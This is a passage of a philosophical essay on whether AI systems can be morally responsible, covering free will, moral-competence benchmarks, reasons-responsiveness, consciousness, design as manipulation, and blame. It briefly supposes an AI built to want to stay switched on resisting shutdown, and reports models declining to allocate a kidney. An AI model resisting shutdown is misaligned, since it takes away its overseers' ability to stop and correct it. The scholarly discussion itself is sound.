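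List argues that a computer can have more than one action open to it even if the exact state of its circuits determines what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of what the dispensing agent believes and wants leaves out the state of each circuit. Many circuit states fit that description, and some might lead to a dose of 4 milligrams and others to 5, so both doses are open at the level of beliefs and goals.

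List would attribute free will to a system only where viewing it as a choosing agent is clearly the better explanation of its behaviour. A chess computer can be described as preferring some moves to others, but a fixed rule that determines each position from the last explains its play just as well, so it doesn't meet this standard. List doesn't claim that any current system does.

He also considers the objection that AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. He compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year, and adds that a drone with the long-term task of guarding a coastline could be active for much longer.

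List and Keshet disagree mainly about whether an account of how a model computes its tokens leaves any room for an account of what it chooses. They disagree less about randomness. List does not think free will requires it. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, and he still chooses it. Randomness is also optional in a language model, because engineers can have the program always take the most probable token.

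List's argument is stronger. A neuroscientist could in principle describe everything that happened in the pharmacist's brain without mentioning choice, and the pharmacist would still have chosen to read her magazine. Keshet can reply that the pharmacist has intrinsic intentionality and the model does not, but then his case depends on that claim, and the facts about sampling add little. His account of training is also incomplete, because it describes models only as learning to predict text that people have written. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded kinds more likely.

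However, current models may have trouble meeting List's condition that an agent's beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine frontier language models in three simulated jobs. In the first, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for a legal review, but there are signs that only immediate action will prevent a spill. In the second, it has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of her budget. In the third, it answers questions about a financial company's data policies. Its instructions favour sending a link, but the customer clearly wants a direct answer.

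The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings, keeping every number and morally relevant fact the same, and also varied the stakes. Each model went through 10,500 trials. With the stakes held fixed, changing the wording alone shifted the rate at which a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. Doing well in one scenario did not predict doing well in another.

The 99-point figure is the extreme case, and the test deliberately uses no human baseline, so it cannot show that people would be steadier. But if a model acts on the leak almost every time under one wording and almost never under another, its behaviour depends mostly on the wording, and a goal such as preventing a spill explains very little of it.

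A system could meet all three of List's conditions and still not be responsible. List thinks great apes plausibly meet them, but that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which non-human animals largely lack.

### Moral understanding

Someone who cannot tell that an act is wrong cannot refrain from it for that reason, so it seems unfair to blame her for doing it. This is a good reason to accept Himma's requirement that moral agents know right from wrong. It is less clear what that knowledge consists of, and whether a language model that gives excellent moral advice has it.

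UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news service, describes recent findings that many people prefer an AI system's ethical reasoning to that of humans, including the writer of the *New York Times* Ethicist column. Joshua May, a philosopher at the university, regards this as evidence of moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate answers. Moral competence requires basing the answers on morally relevant considerations. May is a co-author of Haas and colleagues' 2026 roadmap in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of language models.

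In their roadmap, Haas and colleagues call one obstacle the facsimile problem. Models' training data probably includes the moral dilemmas in existing tests and commentary on them, so a good answer may just reproduce one from that data. The roadmap therefore recommends unfamiliar cases, such as one involving artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Models are also brittle. In one study, they sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

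Another obstacle is that the moral importance of a fact depends on its context. It is usually wrong to lie to one's spouse, but not usually wrong to hide plans for a surprise party, and the day of the week doesn't matter in either case. A good test would vary many such details to see whether a model responds to the ones that matter and ignores the rest. Moral norms also differ between cultures, so Haas and colleagues suggest that each culture may need its own tests. May does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

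Other researchers have started to build tests along these lines. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that older tests point out the morally relevant features in advance and check only the verdict. They score five abilities: finding the relevant features, weighing them, saying what reasons those features provide, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when important information is missing. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also argue that agreement with human verdicts is an inadequate measure.

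Researchers often use one language model to judge another's reasoning, which assumes that the judge has the competence being tested. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this assumption by testing whether a model keeps identifying the same moral features when a case changes in ways that should not matter.

The most optimistic results come from a dispute about *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), which presents its benchmark as a test of moral reasoning rather than outcomes. For each dilemma, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Models then wrote their own analyses, and an automated judge checked how many of those points they covered. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that this was unfair, because nobody puts every relevant consideration into a single essay. Zhu and Lazar instead asked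 the models to write the list, as the philosophers had done.

On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by three frontier models captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' content, while the same models' essays had scored between 68.2 and 71.9. On another set of 100 dilemmas, points found only in the lists by eleven models outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that points should be general. Rewriting those lists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

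This is good evidence that language models can identify moral considerations. But the small models did almost as well as the best ones. LLaMA 3.2 3B, tiny by current standards, captured 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' content, although its essays scored only 54.4. The task therefore probably depends mostly on knowing what people tend to find relevant. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations shows knowledge, and that organising them into a sound answer is a different ability.

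There is also some evidence that models lean towards majority opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' and people's judgements on real dilemmas. The judgements matched where most people agreed, but where people were divided, the models relied on a narrower range of values than people did.

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) proposes judging artificial moral agents by how they function rather than by what they understand. Older criteria often assumed that engineers could see how a system reached its decisions, which they cannot do with a language model. The paper's ten replacement criteria include sensitivity to context. This approach is sensible for a hospital choosing which agent to buy. It is less satisfactory as an account of responsibility, because an agent can function well without acting for moral reasons, as Kant's shopkeeper does when he charges fair prices out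 of self-interest.

### Reasons-responsiveness

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a responsible agent must act from a process that responds to reasons. Jones, in Frankfurt's example, meets this condition because he acted on his own ordinary deliberation, which could have led him to decide differently given a strong reason not to act. A man with an overwhelming compulsion to steal does not meet it, because he would steal even with a policeman standing beside him.

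Requiring a process that always follows the best reasons would be too strict, because it would excuse anyone who knowingly did wrong out of weakness. Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only that there be at least one possible situation in which the agent would have a sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognise it, and act on it.

Sekatskaya thinks that weak responsiveness is enough for both people and machines, and that current language models arguably have some. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims often conflict, just as it is hard to be both a completely honest critic and a helpful friend to someone who has written a mediocre novel. Sekatskaya argues that no exact algorithm could handle such cases unless the model could keep track of users' reasons. She then asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons couldn't respond to its own.

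She infers this from what the task seems to require and does not test it. A court interpreter also has to follow a defendant's reasons closely to translate them well, but doesn't act on them. So a model might be very good at tracking what users want and why without having any reasons of its own.

Weak responsiveness is also less than Fischer and Ravizza finally required. Suppose a nurse switches off every alarm on his ward, and would leave them on only if a bishop were visiting. There is one situation in which he would respond to a reason, but he plainly does not understand why alarms matter. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require an agent to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can make sense of. The agent need not always act on the reasons it recognises. (They also require that the process be the agent's own, which on their view depends on its history.)

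Libert and colleagues' experiment tested something close to this requirement by raising the stakes of each scenario in five steps. The chemical leak grew from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and the price of the upgrade rose from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. A model that recognised these reasons in an intelligible pattern might change its decision at some point as the stakes rose, but would not keep switching back and forth.

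The researchers combined this condition with three others. A model's decisions had to stay the same under different wordings, and they could not resemble coin tosses. The model also could not choose an option when everyone affected preferred another that the relevant authorities permitted. None of the nine models met all four conditions across all three scenarios.

Like wording, irrelevant emotional details can change models' moral judgements. Zhu and Lazar, who are generally sceptical of pessimistic findings, cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which such details shifted judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

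Current models are probably weakly reasons-responsive, because a good reason surely changes what they do in some situations. There is much less evidence that they recognise reasons in the regular way that Fischer and Ravizza require. People's moral judgements can also depend on wording, so the standard has to allow for some inconsistency, but a shift of 99 points is hard to reconcile with any version of it.

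### Moral judgements and decisions

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared how language models judge responsibility with the decisions they make afterwards. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. Each model played a survey participant and read about two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient A had no harmful habits, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. The paper compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study.

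Models' answers about whether Patient B was responsible for the habit matched people's almost exactly. In related cases where Patient B had given up the habit, models and people gave different answers about who should receive the kidney.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for the habit (scale of 1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| The kidney should go to Patient A | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |
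| Deciding by the habit would be unfair (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |

Most of the models preferred to decide at random. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a principled refusal rather than a failure of the models to act on their own judgement. It is consistent to think that a smoker is responsible for smoking and that hospitals should not ration kidneys by responsibility. Most models that took both positions first acknowledged in their written reasoning that Patient B was responsible, then set this aside on grounds of fairness. The preference for a random choice persisted when the researchers reworded the option as flipping a coin.

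These results show that the models' answers are consistent with one another, but they are weak evidence that the models act for moral reasons. The kidney allocation was hypothetical, so it was another survey answer rather than an action. The models' written reasoning may not have produced their answers. Training that discourages apparently discriminatory replies could also explain much of the pattern. Hosseini and colleagues think it cannot explain all of it, partly because the models rated decisions based on the habit as unfair, but the same training could easily encourage that rating.

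The models also applied something like the knowledge condition for responsibility more strictly than the human participants did. When Patient B had no access to information about the health risks, the models' ratings of responsibility fell sharply, while people's hardly changed. The share of answers giving the kidney to Patient A also fell, from 37.4 per cent to 12.6 per cent among models without extended reasoning. However, a model can apply this condition correctly to a patient without meeting the condition itself.

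To find out whether a model acts for moral reasons, researchers would need a different kind of experiment, in which the model's decisions have real effects and the morally relevant facts favour one option while the prospect of pleasing someone favours another. Libert and colleagues' case of the elderly customer comes fairly close, since the company wants suitable sales and the customer may be unable to judge what she can afford. Even there, a model might decline to recommend the upgrade only because it has learned that developers disapprove of exploiting vulnerable customers.

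### Consciousness

Himma suspects that moral agency presupposes consciousness, and also connects consciousness with accountability, because only a being with experiences can find punishment unpleasant. Carissa Véliz makes a more direct argument in a 2021 paper about "moral zombies". A philosophical zombie behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms cannot be moral agents for the same reason.

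Her reason is that one has to have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. To a system that feels nothing, values are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. In her view, a being that doesn't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. Even if the dispensing agent gives a high weight to a patient's pain, it lacks the feeling that makes pain matter.

It is possible to take a pain seriously without having had it. For example, a midwife who has never given birth can understand why a woman in labour should have pain relief. Véliz can answer that the midwife has felt other pains and can imagine this one from them, which the dispensing agent cannot do. Her argument therefore requires only that a moral agent have felt something, which makes it harder to refute with human examples.

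Companies are a better counterexample to Véliz's argument. Most philosophers count institutions as moral agents, and hardly anyone thinks that a company itself feels pain. But a company consists of people who do, and they can tell the board why an injury matters. The dispensing agent has no members and has only learned from what many people have written about their suffering. Véliz's argument fails if those descriptions can replace experience in moral understanding, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

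List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He defines free will by criteria that an outside observer can apply, so a philosophical zombie could have it. This does not answer Véliz, because List agrees that responsibility also requires moral cognition, which she thinks an unfeeling system lacks. But it suggests that the dispute about consciousness should focus on moral understanding rather than choice.

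One can also hold that a responsible agent must be conscious, but not necessarily of everything relevant to its act. The babysitter who forgot the child's allergy was conscious but unaware of something he should have remembered. If Véliz is right, the dispensing agent is not aware of anything.

Freire and colleagues point out that no generally accepted theory of consciousness exists to settle whether AI systems are conscious. Functionalist theories imply that a machine with the right organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of, while other theories tie consciousness to features of living bodies and brains. In a survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1 per cent that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024, rising to 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100. These figures are opinions, and the 1 per cent estimate concerns systems that are now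 old.

Asking the dispensing agent will not settle the matter either. If it tells a nurse that it feels terrible about an overdose, many people have written the same words after hurting someone, and a good language model could produce them whether or not it felt anything.

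## Does being designed by others rule out responsibility?

Suppose engineers build a dispensing agent that understands right and wrong, controls what it does and is even conscious. Its history would still be very different from the pharmacist's, because a company would have made it for a purpose the company chose. Some philosophers think this history alone would prevent it from being responsible. Their argument comes from the free will debate, in which philosophers imagine cases where someone secretly shapes another person's mind.

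### The manipulation argument

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact present state. She creates a zygote in a woman named Mary, choosing its make-up so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform the act that brings about the event. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates rationally, judges that the act is best, and performs it. If the act is a murder, many people feel that Ernie is not responsible for it, although he is sane and self-controlled and Diana has not interfered with his mind since she made the zygote.

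De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, explain how philosophers use such cases against compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Applied to Ernie, the argument is:

1. Ernie is not responsible for the act.
2. Nothing that matters to responsibility distinguishes Ernie from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
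3. Therefore ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for their acts either.

Derk Pereboom supports step 2 with four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason that way. In the third, an egoistic society gives him the same tendencies as he grows up, and in the fourth, an ordinary deterministic upbringing does. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that if Plum is not responsible in the first case, he is not responsible in any of them.

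Hard-line compatibilists reject step 1 and say that Ernie is responsible. Michael McKenna, for example, takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible after an ordinary upbringing, and so should also be undecided about the Plum whom the neuroscientists control. Soft-line compatibilists accept that Ernie is not responsible, but reject step 2 and look for a difference between him and ordinary people.

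Mele thinks the way an agent came by its values can be such a difference. In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's values and replace them with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she thinks about it, fully approves of her new life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they now have the same values and reflect on them in the same way. In *Manipulated Agents*, he likewise holds that two very similar agents can do the same kind of deed and only one of them be responsible for it, because of how each came to be as they are.

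Beth's case is easier to explain than Ernie's. The brainwashers bypassed her ability to decide what to value, while Ernie had no such ability when Diana created his zygote. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that Bernie's zygote came about in the ordinary way. Nobody bypassed this ability in either of them. A newly built robot resembles Ernie more than Beth, so bypassing cannot explain why the robot would lack responsibility.

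### Robots with the wrong kind of history

Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's view to robots. Critics usually name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. To avoid this exchange, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) grants for the sake of argument that engineers could give robots every capacity of a moral agent, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that such robots would still not be responsible, and they defend the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*.

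They rely on Mele's account of what makes a value authentic. On this account, an agent does not hold a value authentically if it is compelled to have it, unless the agent arranged the compulsion itself. Compulsion requires that the agent cannot get rid of the value or greatly weaken it. Mele applies this even to a being that a devil creates with such values already in place, where there was nothing to bypass. The argument about robots is then roughly this:

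1. Only an agent that is autonomous to some extent can be morally responsible.
2. Autonomy requires authentic values, and an agent does not authentically hold a value that something else gave it and that it cannot shed.
3. A robot needs some built-in goal, because without one it would do nothing and would not even learn.
4. Engineers give the robot this goal, and the robot cannot shed it.
5. Therefore the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in that goal.

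A reward function is a built-in goal that gives a learning program a score to maximise. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a learning robot can surprise its designers, but since the reward function guides what it learns, they don't think learning makes it autonomous. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed he grows uncomfortable, goes through a crisis and ends up as a peace activist. They doubt that anyone can imagine the same story about a robot.

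Hakli and Mäkelä accept step 1 of the manipulation argument but need step 2 to be false. If ordinary people are like Ernie, as robots are, then people are not responsible either, and robots are no less responsible than people. So Hakli and Mäkelä have to find something that robots and Ernie share but most people lack.

### Design as covert manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to manipulation, but first distinguishes what an agent can do from how it chooses. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and will block anything Y does that would spare Z. Y can still choose between ruining Z's reputation and emptying Z's bank account. If Y wants to do one of these things, Y may be responsible for it despite X's restrictions. But if X secretly alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything except harming Z, Y is not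 responsible.

Courtenage thinks a design affects machines in both ways. People build a machine to achieve some goal, and they can be confident it will only if the design also shapes how it chooses. A face-recognition system that sorts people into likely liars and others cannot add a category for people it likes, or stop because it disagrees with the method. Courtenage concludes that the system's design permanently excuses it, as secret manipulation would excuse a person.

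Courtenage makes an exception for designs so general that they steer a machine only loosely. For example, engineers might build a robot to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from people who seem happy. There may be some threshold of influence below which a machine is free enough to be responsible, but Courtenage doesn't say where that threshold lies or how to measure influence.

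*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* recounts a case of Mele's that makes such a threshold plausible. Carl has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator gives him a resistible urge to eat one, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Carl also gets similar urges in the ordinary way, and it is hard to believe that his responsibility for eating a snack depends on where that day's urge came from. If it doesn't, the strength of an influence can matter more than whether someone else deliberately caused it.

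### Do people choose what they are?

Hakli and Mäkelä think a machine's origins can count against its being responsible, even though people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. In their view, responsibility depends on how outside causes shaped the agent, not on whether they did, and engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up.

However, they also accept Mele's view that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, which makes it hard to see how people pass the test. Evolution gave most parents a love for their children that they did not choose and could not shed. A father who lies to the police to protect his son acts out of that love, and he is still responsible for the lie.

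Hakli and Mäkelä could instead say that only values given by another agent undermine responsibility. Robots and Ernie would then not be responsible, but the father still could be. But De Marco and Cyr discuss a case that counts against this view. Natalie is one of the kindest people alive until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, sees no good reason not to, and does it. Many people will excuse her, although nobody manipulated her. Perhaps she is excused because, like Beth, she lost values that were already hers. If so, Ernie's case needs a separate explanation. Replacing Diana with a storm would not help to explain it, because a zygote that natural forces put together is just an ordinary zygote. Ernie differs from Bernie only in that Diana planned him.

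That would be enough under a condition Gudmunsen proposes in the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*. An agent is not autonomous with respect to an action if the action's "causal source" is what some other agent did. The causal source is the earlier factor with the strongest and most stable causal connection to the action. On this view, Ernie is not autonomous, because the source of his act is Diana's choice of zygote. The father's love, by contrast, has a long evolutionary history that nobody planned, and no single person's decision is behind it.

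Gudmunsen concludes that design usually undermines autonomy but does not have to. A machine could be autonomous if engineers set up an evolutionary process and the machine's actions depend more on evolutionary forces than on anything the engineers did. A random process might also work, but Gudmunsen thinks an evolutionary one is more achievable. The evolutionary condition would be difficult to meet in practice, because engineers who run artificial evolution also choose what counts as success. If they keep only the dispensing programs that give safe doses, the safe dosing still seems to come from the engineers.

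Hard-liners think the search for a special historical condition is a mistake. Gary Watson argues that if people would be unfree because someone else deliberately controlled how they turned out, they must also be unfree if natural causes controlled it. Harry Frankfurt holds that responsibility depends on whether a person identifies with the motives he acts on, whatever caused them. Ernie and Bernie deliberate in the same way and endorse the same motives, so for Frankfurt they are equally responsible. McKenna adds that religious converts and new parents sometimes change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, which makes it less strange to regard people as responsible after such a change.

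A hard-liner still has to explain why Ernie *seems* innocent. One explanation is that Diana's guilt distracts people from his. Mele answers this by stipulating that Diana is mad and so not responsible. Paul Russell suggests instead that Ernie is responsible but that Diana is in no position to blame him. On that view, the company could hardly blame its dispensing agent for the overdose, but the company's role would not stop the patient from doing so.

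John Martin Fischer agrees that manipulated agents lack autonomy but denies that responsibility requires it. Véliz, in *Moral zombies*, likewise holds that inauthentic agents can be morally responsible, though she denies that algorithms are moral agents. Anyone who shares this view of responsibility can accept everything Hakli and Mäkelä say about a robot's history and still reject their conclusion, because they would consider the first step of the argument false.

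### Training a machine and choosing its acts

Diana arranges one particular act, whereas engineers usually don't choose particular acts. Nobody at the company wanted the dispensing agent to give 50 milligrams, and nobody could have predicted that it would. If Ernie is excused because Diana planned his act, this difference seems important.

Manipulation can excuse someone even if the manipulator cannot predict the result, so unpredictability does less than one might expect to show that a designed agent is responsible. Pereboom's neuroscientists are fallible, and in his second case they manipulate a man many years before he commits murder. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a kind woman to whom manipulators give a killer's values. Her universe is not deterministic, and until the last moment she might kill either of two neighbours or pass out. She kills one of them. Most people who excuse the other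 victims of manipulation will probably excuse her too. Courtenage similarly argues that random choice cannot free machines from their design, because it is part of that design.

How much of the machine's conduct the designers settled matters more. If the company trains its agent to cut costs even where that endangers patients, a dangerous dose that saves money comes fairly directly from the company's choice. But if the company trains the agent on a broad range of medical and moral questions, and the agent later reaches a conclusion about sedatives that nobody there had considered, the company's choice explains much less. A general-purpose language model is closer to Courtenage's happy robot than to the face-recognition system, though developers also train such models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which is a fairly specific character.

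Language models also raise doubt about the claim that a robot cannot shed its goal. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward function as something the robot wants. But a language model's reward function is usually part of the training program. It determines how training adjusts the model's parameters, and it is normally no longer used when the hospital uses the model. Any goals the finished model has come from training and may differ from what the reward measured.

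Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the developers still produced those goals, and that the model cannot retrain itself. That is fair, but current models' values may be too unstable rather than too fixed. In the experiment by Libert and colleagues, rewording a scenario could reverse a model's decision. An agent whose priorities change so easily is hardly stuck with its values. It is not autonomous either, but that is because it lacks stable values rather than because of who made it.

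### Revising what one was given

The soldier's son adopted his father's values and later gave them up, and perhaps a machine could do the same. Dennett thought that a man with an implanted belief could be responsible if he was able to check that belief and drop it. An agent's ability to revise its initial values and beliefs might therefore matter more than where they came from.

Courtenage argues that a machine would not become free by rewriting its own code. It would judge every proposed change by the standards of its original design, or by later standards derived from them, so it could never evaluate that design independently.

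But people cannot step outside everything they were given either. The mercenary's discomfort at killing also came from somewhere, perhaps from ordinary human sympathy or from a neighbour kinder than his father. He used one part of what he had been given to criticise another, which is probably the only way anyone revises their values. If that is enough for the mercenary, Courtenage needs to explain why a machine that did the same would remain under its designers' control.

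One explanation is that people receive their values from many sources that nobody coordinates. A father cannot arrange his son's sympathies, schoolfriends and reading so that they never conflict with his own wishes. A company has much more control over a machine, and could train it so that every part supports the same conclusion. The hospital's agent might criticise its own dosing rules at length but always decide to keep them. This gives a reason to distrust the agent's reflection, but the reason depends on how the company used its control. A company that trained its agent on conflicting moral views and allowed it to disagree with the company would have left it more room to revise its values.

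*Designing responsible agents* (Gudmunsen, 2025) connects Hakli and Mäkelä's argument with philosophers' replies to cases like Ernie's. Each of these replies leaves room for responsible artificial agents, and Gudmunsen concludes that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. The replies differ in how much they require of engineers. For a hard-liner like Frankfurt, it would be enough to build an agent with the right capacities. On a historical view, engineers would also have to give it the right kind of origin, which could be much harder.

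### Corporations as a test case

People create companies for a purpose, write rules for the companies' decisions, and can limit their actions. If being made for someone else's purpose rules out responsibility, companies cannot be responsible either. Yet many philosophers think companies are responsible, although Hakli and Mäkelä say that the standard view excludes groups from responsibility.

Peter French bases corporate responsibility on what he calls a Corporate Internal Decision Structure, which consists of a chart of roles and the policies by which the company makes decisions. When people act within this structure, the result can be an intention of the company itself. Suppose the company that built the dispensing agent has a policy of weighing the cost of a recall, and its board delays one to save money. Saving money is then the company's reason for the delay, even if one director voted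 for it for personal reasons.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors must decide whether to recall a pump. They agree that they should if it has a fault and such a fault would be dangerous.

| | Does the pump have the fault? | Would such a fault be dangerous? | Should the company recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
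| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the three directors think the pump has the fault, and most think such a fault would be dangerous, but only one favours a recall. If the company's rule is to vote on the first two questions and act on the answers, it will recall the pump against the judgement of the other two directors. So counting the members' views on a question does not always reveal what the company has concluded about it.

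On List and Pettit's account, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice in which it could do good or bad, can understand the options and get the evidence it needs to judge them, and has the control to choose between them. A company with a working board and a safety department can plausibly meet all three conditions when it decides about a recall.

None of the conditions explicitly requires a body, feelings or a particular kind of history. In 2021, List extended the comparison to AI. He argued that AI systems, like groups, are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world, and that they too might be responsible under certain conditions. The dispensing agent faces morally important choices every day. It is still unclear whether it can understand them, but on List's view, the fact that it is a machine does not rule out responsibility.

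Courtenage objects that List judges agents by how they function, and that this test would miss secret manipulation. Beth functions just as Ann does, so someone who observed only their present behaviour would have no reason to excuse Beth. This objection has force for anyone who shares Mele's judgement about Beth. But it also applies to companies, and Courtenage wants to maintain that companies can be morally responsible.

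### Do corporations qualify only because people belong to them?

Courtenage's solution is that a company consists of people whose wills its founders did not design. Its decisions depend on what its members think and do, and members can bring in values the founders never considered, such as concern for the environment. A company's design therefore controls it only partly, and Courtenage holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent. A machine's users and developers are not parts of it, so their freedom does not become the machine's.

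Stephanie Collins also thinks that groups can be responsible and AI systems cannot. According to *Artificial Moral Agency*, she holds that a group can respond to moral reasons because its members do. Gudmunsen agrees that a machine cannot respond to moral reasons in this way, but thinks it might do so in another way, for instance by learning from how people respond to them. In Gudmunsen's view, no system has yet done this well enough, but it seems feasible.

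Human members may well help a company respond to moral reasons, but it is less clear that they make it *free*, as Courtenage's argument requires. In the recall case, the company's rule led to a decision that went against what most of the directors wanted, so their freedom did not directly make the company free.

Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that groups have human members. They think it would be unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members remain in control of it. The members' purpose becomes the core of the group's values, and the procedure they set up becomes the group's way of reflecting on those values. The members also designed the gap between the group's judgement and their own. The group can act only through its members, each of whom controls their own part. So if the company recalls the pump although two directors disagree,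 the directors are still responsible, since they chose to follow the rule.

This account fits a small board that wrote its own rules better than a large company, where the rules may be older than any of the staff and perhaps nobody can change them alone. Hakli and Mäkelä also accept that it does not carry over fully to robots, which can act without continuous human control once they are running, so their case against robots depends on Mele.

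Some philosophers have suggested that people and machines can form a hybrid group that is responsible, but Hakli and Mäkelä reject this in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. Hybrid groups are a good test of whether a group needs human members to be responsible. Suppose the company replaces its directors one at a time with programs that read the same reports and vote under the same rules. For List and Pettit, the company stays responsible as long as it still meets their three conditions. Whether it does depends on how well the programs understand what they are voting on.

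Courtenage's view implies that the company remains responsible while it has any human director whose will is not part of the design, and stops being responsible when the last such director leaves. That change seems too abrupt, especially if the programs had been outvoting her for years. Courtenage could instead say that the company becomes less responsible with each replacement. But if the last director made no difference to the company's decisions, it is hard to see how her presence could have kept it responsible.

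## Does it make sense to blame or punish a machine?

If a court fines a company for causing a death, the company loses something it wanted to keep. The dispensing agent seems to have nothing comparable to lose. The hospital could switch it off or destroy it, and as far as anyone knows, the agent would not mind.

Robert Sparrow built an argument on this point in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 paper about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could be responsible for the war crime. His reason for ruling out the aircraft itself is roughly this:

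1. An agent can be responsible for a wrong only if it is possible to punish the agent for it.
2. It is possible to punish only something that can suffer.
3. The aircraft cannot suffer.
4. Therefore the aircraft is not responsible.

Step 1 concerns the kind of thing an agent is. A murderer who dies during his crime escapes punishment, but he was still the kind of agent that can be punished. Step 2 looks too narrow, because a fine punishes a company without making it feel anything. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) give a wider list of ways to harm something: causing it pain, frustrating its desires, setting back its interests or lowering its quality of life. But they doubt that blame could harm current AI systems in any of these ways. They think such systems can have desires, but see no reason to assume that these include a desire not to be blamed.

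Engineers could perhaps build an agent that wants to stay switched on, so that switching it off would frustrate it. But that would also give the agent a motive to resist when the hospital needs to stop it. Christian List has suggested that AI systems could have assets or insurance to pay fines and compensation. Compensation would help the patient, but a fine would only use up money people had set aside for the purpose.

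John Danaher (2016) described one form of responsibility gap, which he called a retribution gap. When a robot does serious harm, people want to punish someone, but the robot is not a suitable target and perhaps none of the people behind it deserves punishment. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, add that victims may then feel they have not had justice, and cite Danaher's warning about scapegoating and even vigilantism.

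Suppose everyone involved in the overdose took reasonable care, and the patient's family has received compensation but still wants someone to suffer for it. Whether the family is denied something it is owed depends on whether it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer. Altehenger and Menges reject that idea. If they are right, the gap denies the family nothing it is owed, but their anger is still real. The hospital may dismiss the pharmacist to calm them, which would be unjust on almost any theory of punishment.

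### Correction and remorse

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü proposed a machine equivalent of remorse but did not specify how it would work. After giving an overdose, a drug-dispensing agent with such a mechanism might stop its pump, report the error, and ask the pharmacist to confirm every similar dose for the next six months.

Correcting the agent would serve most of the practical aims of punishment better than making it suffer. A person can suffer for a mistake and still repeat it, whereas engineers can test whether a correction works. If it doesn't, the hospital can disconnect the agent. The exception is deterrence, since, as Stuart and Kneer observe, nobody can warn other AI systems by publicly unplugging a guilty one. But the company can send the same correction to every copy of the agent, so it doesn't need to deter them.

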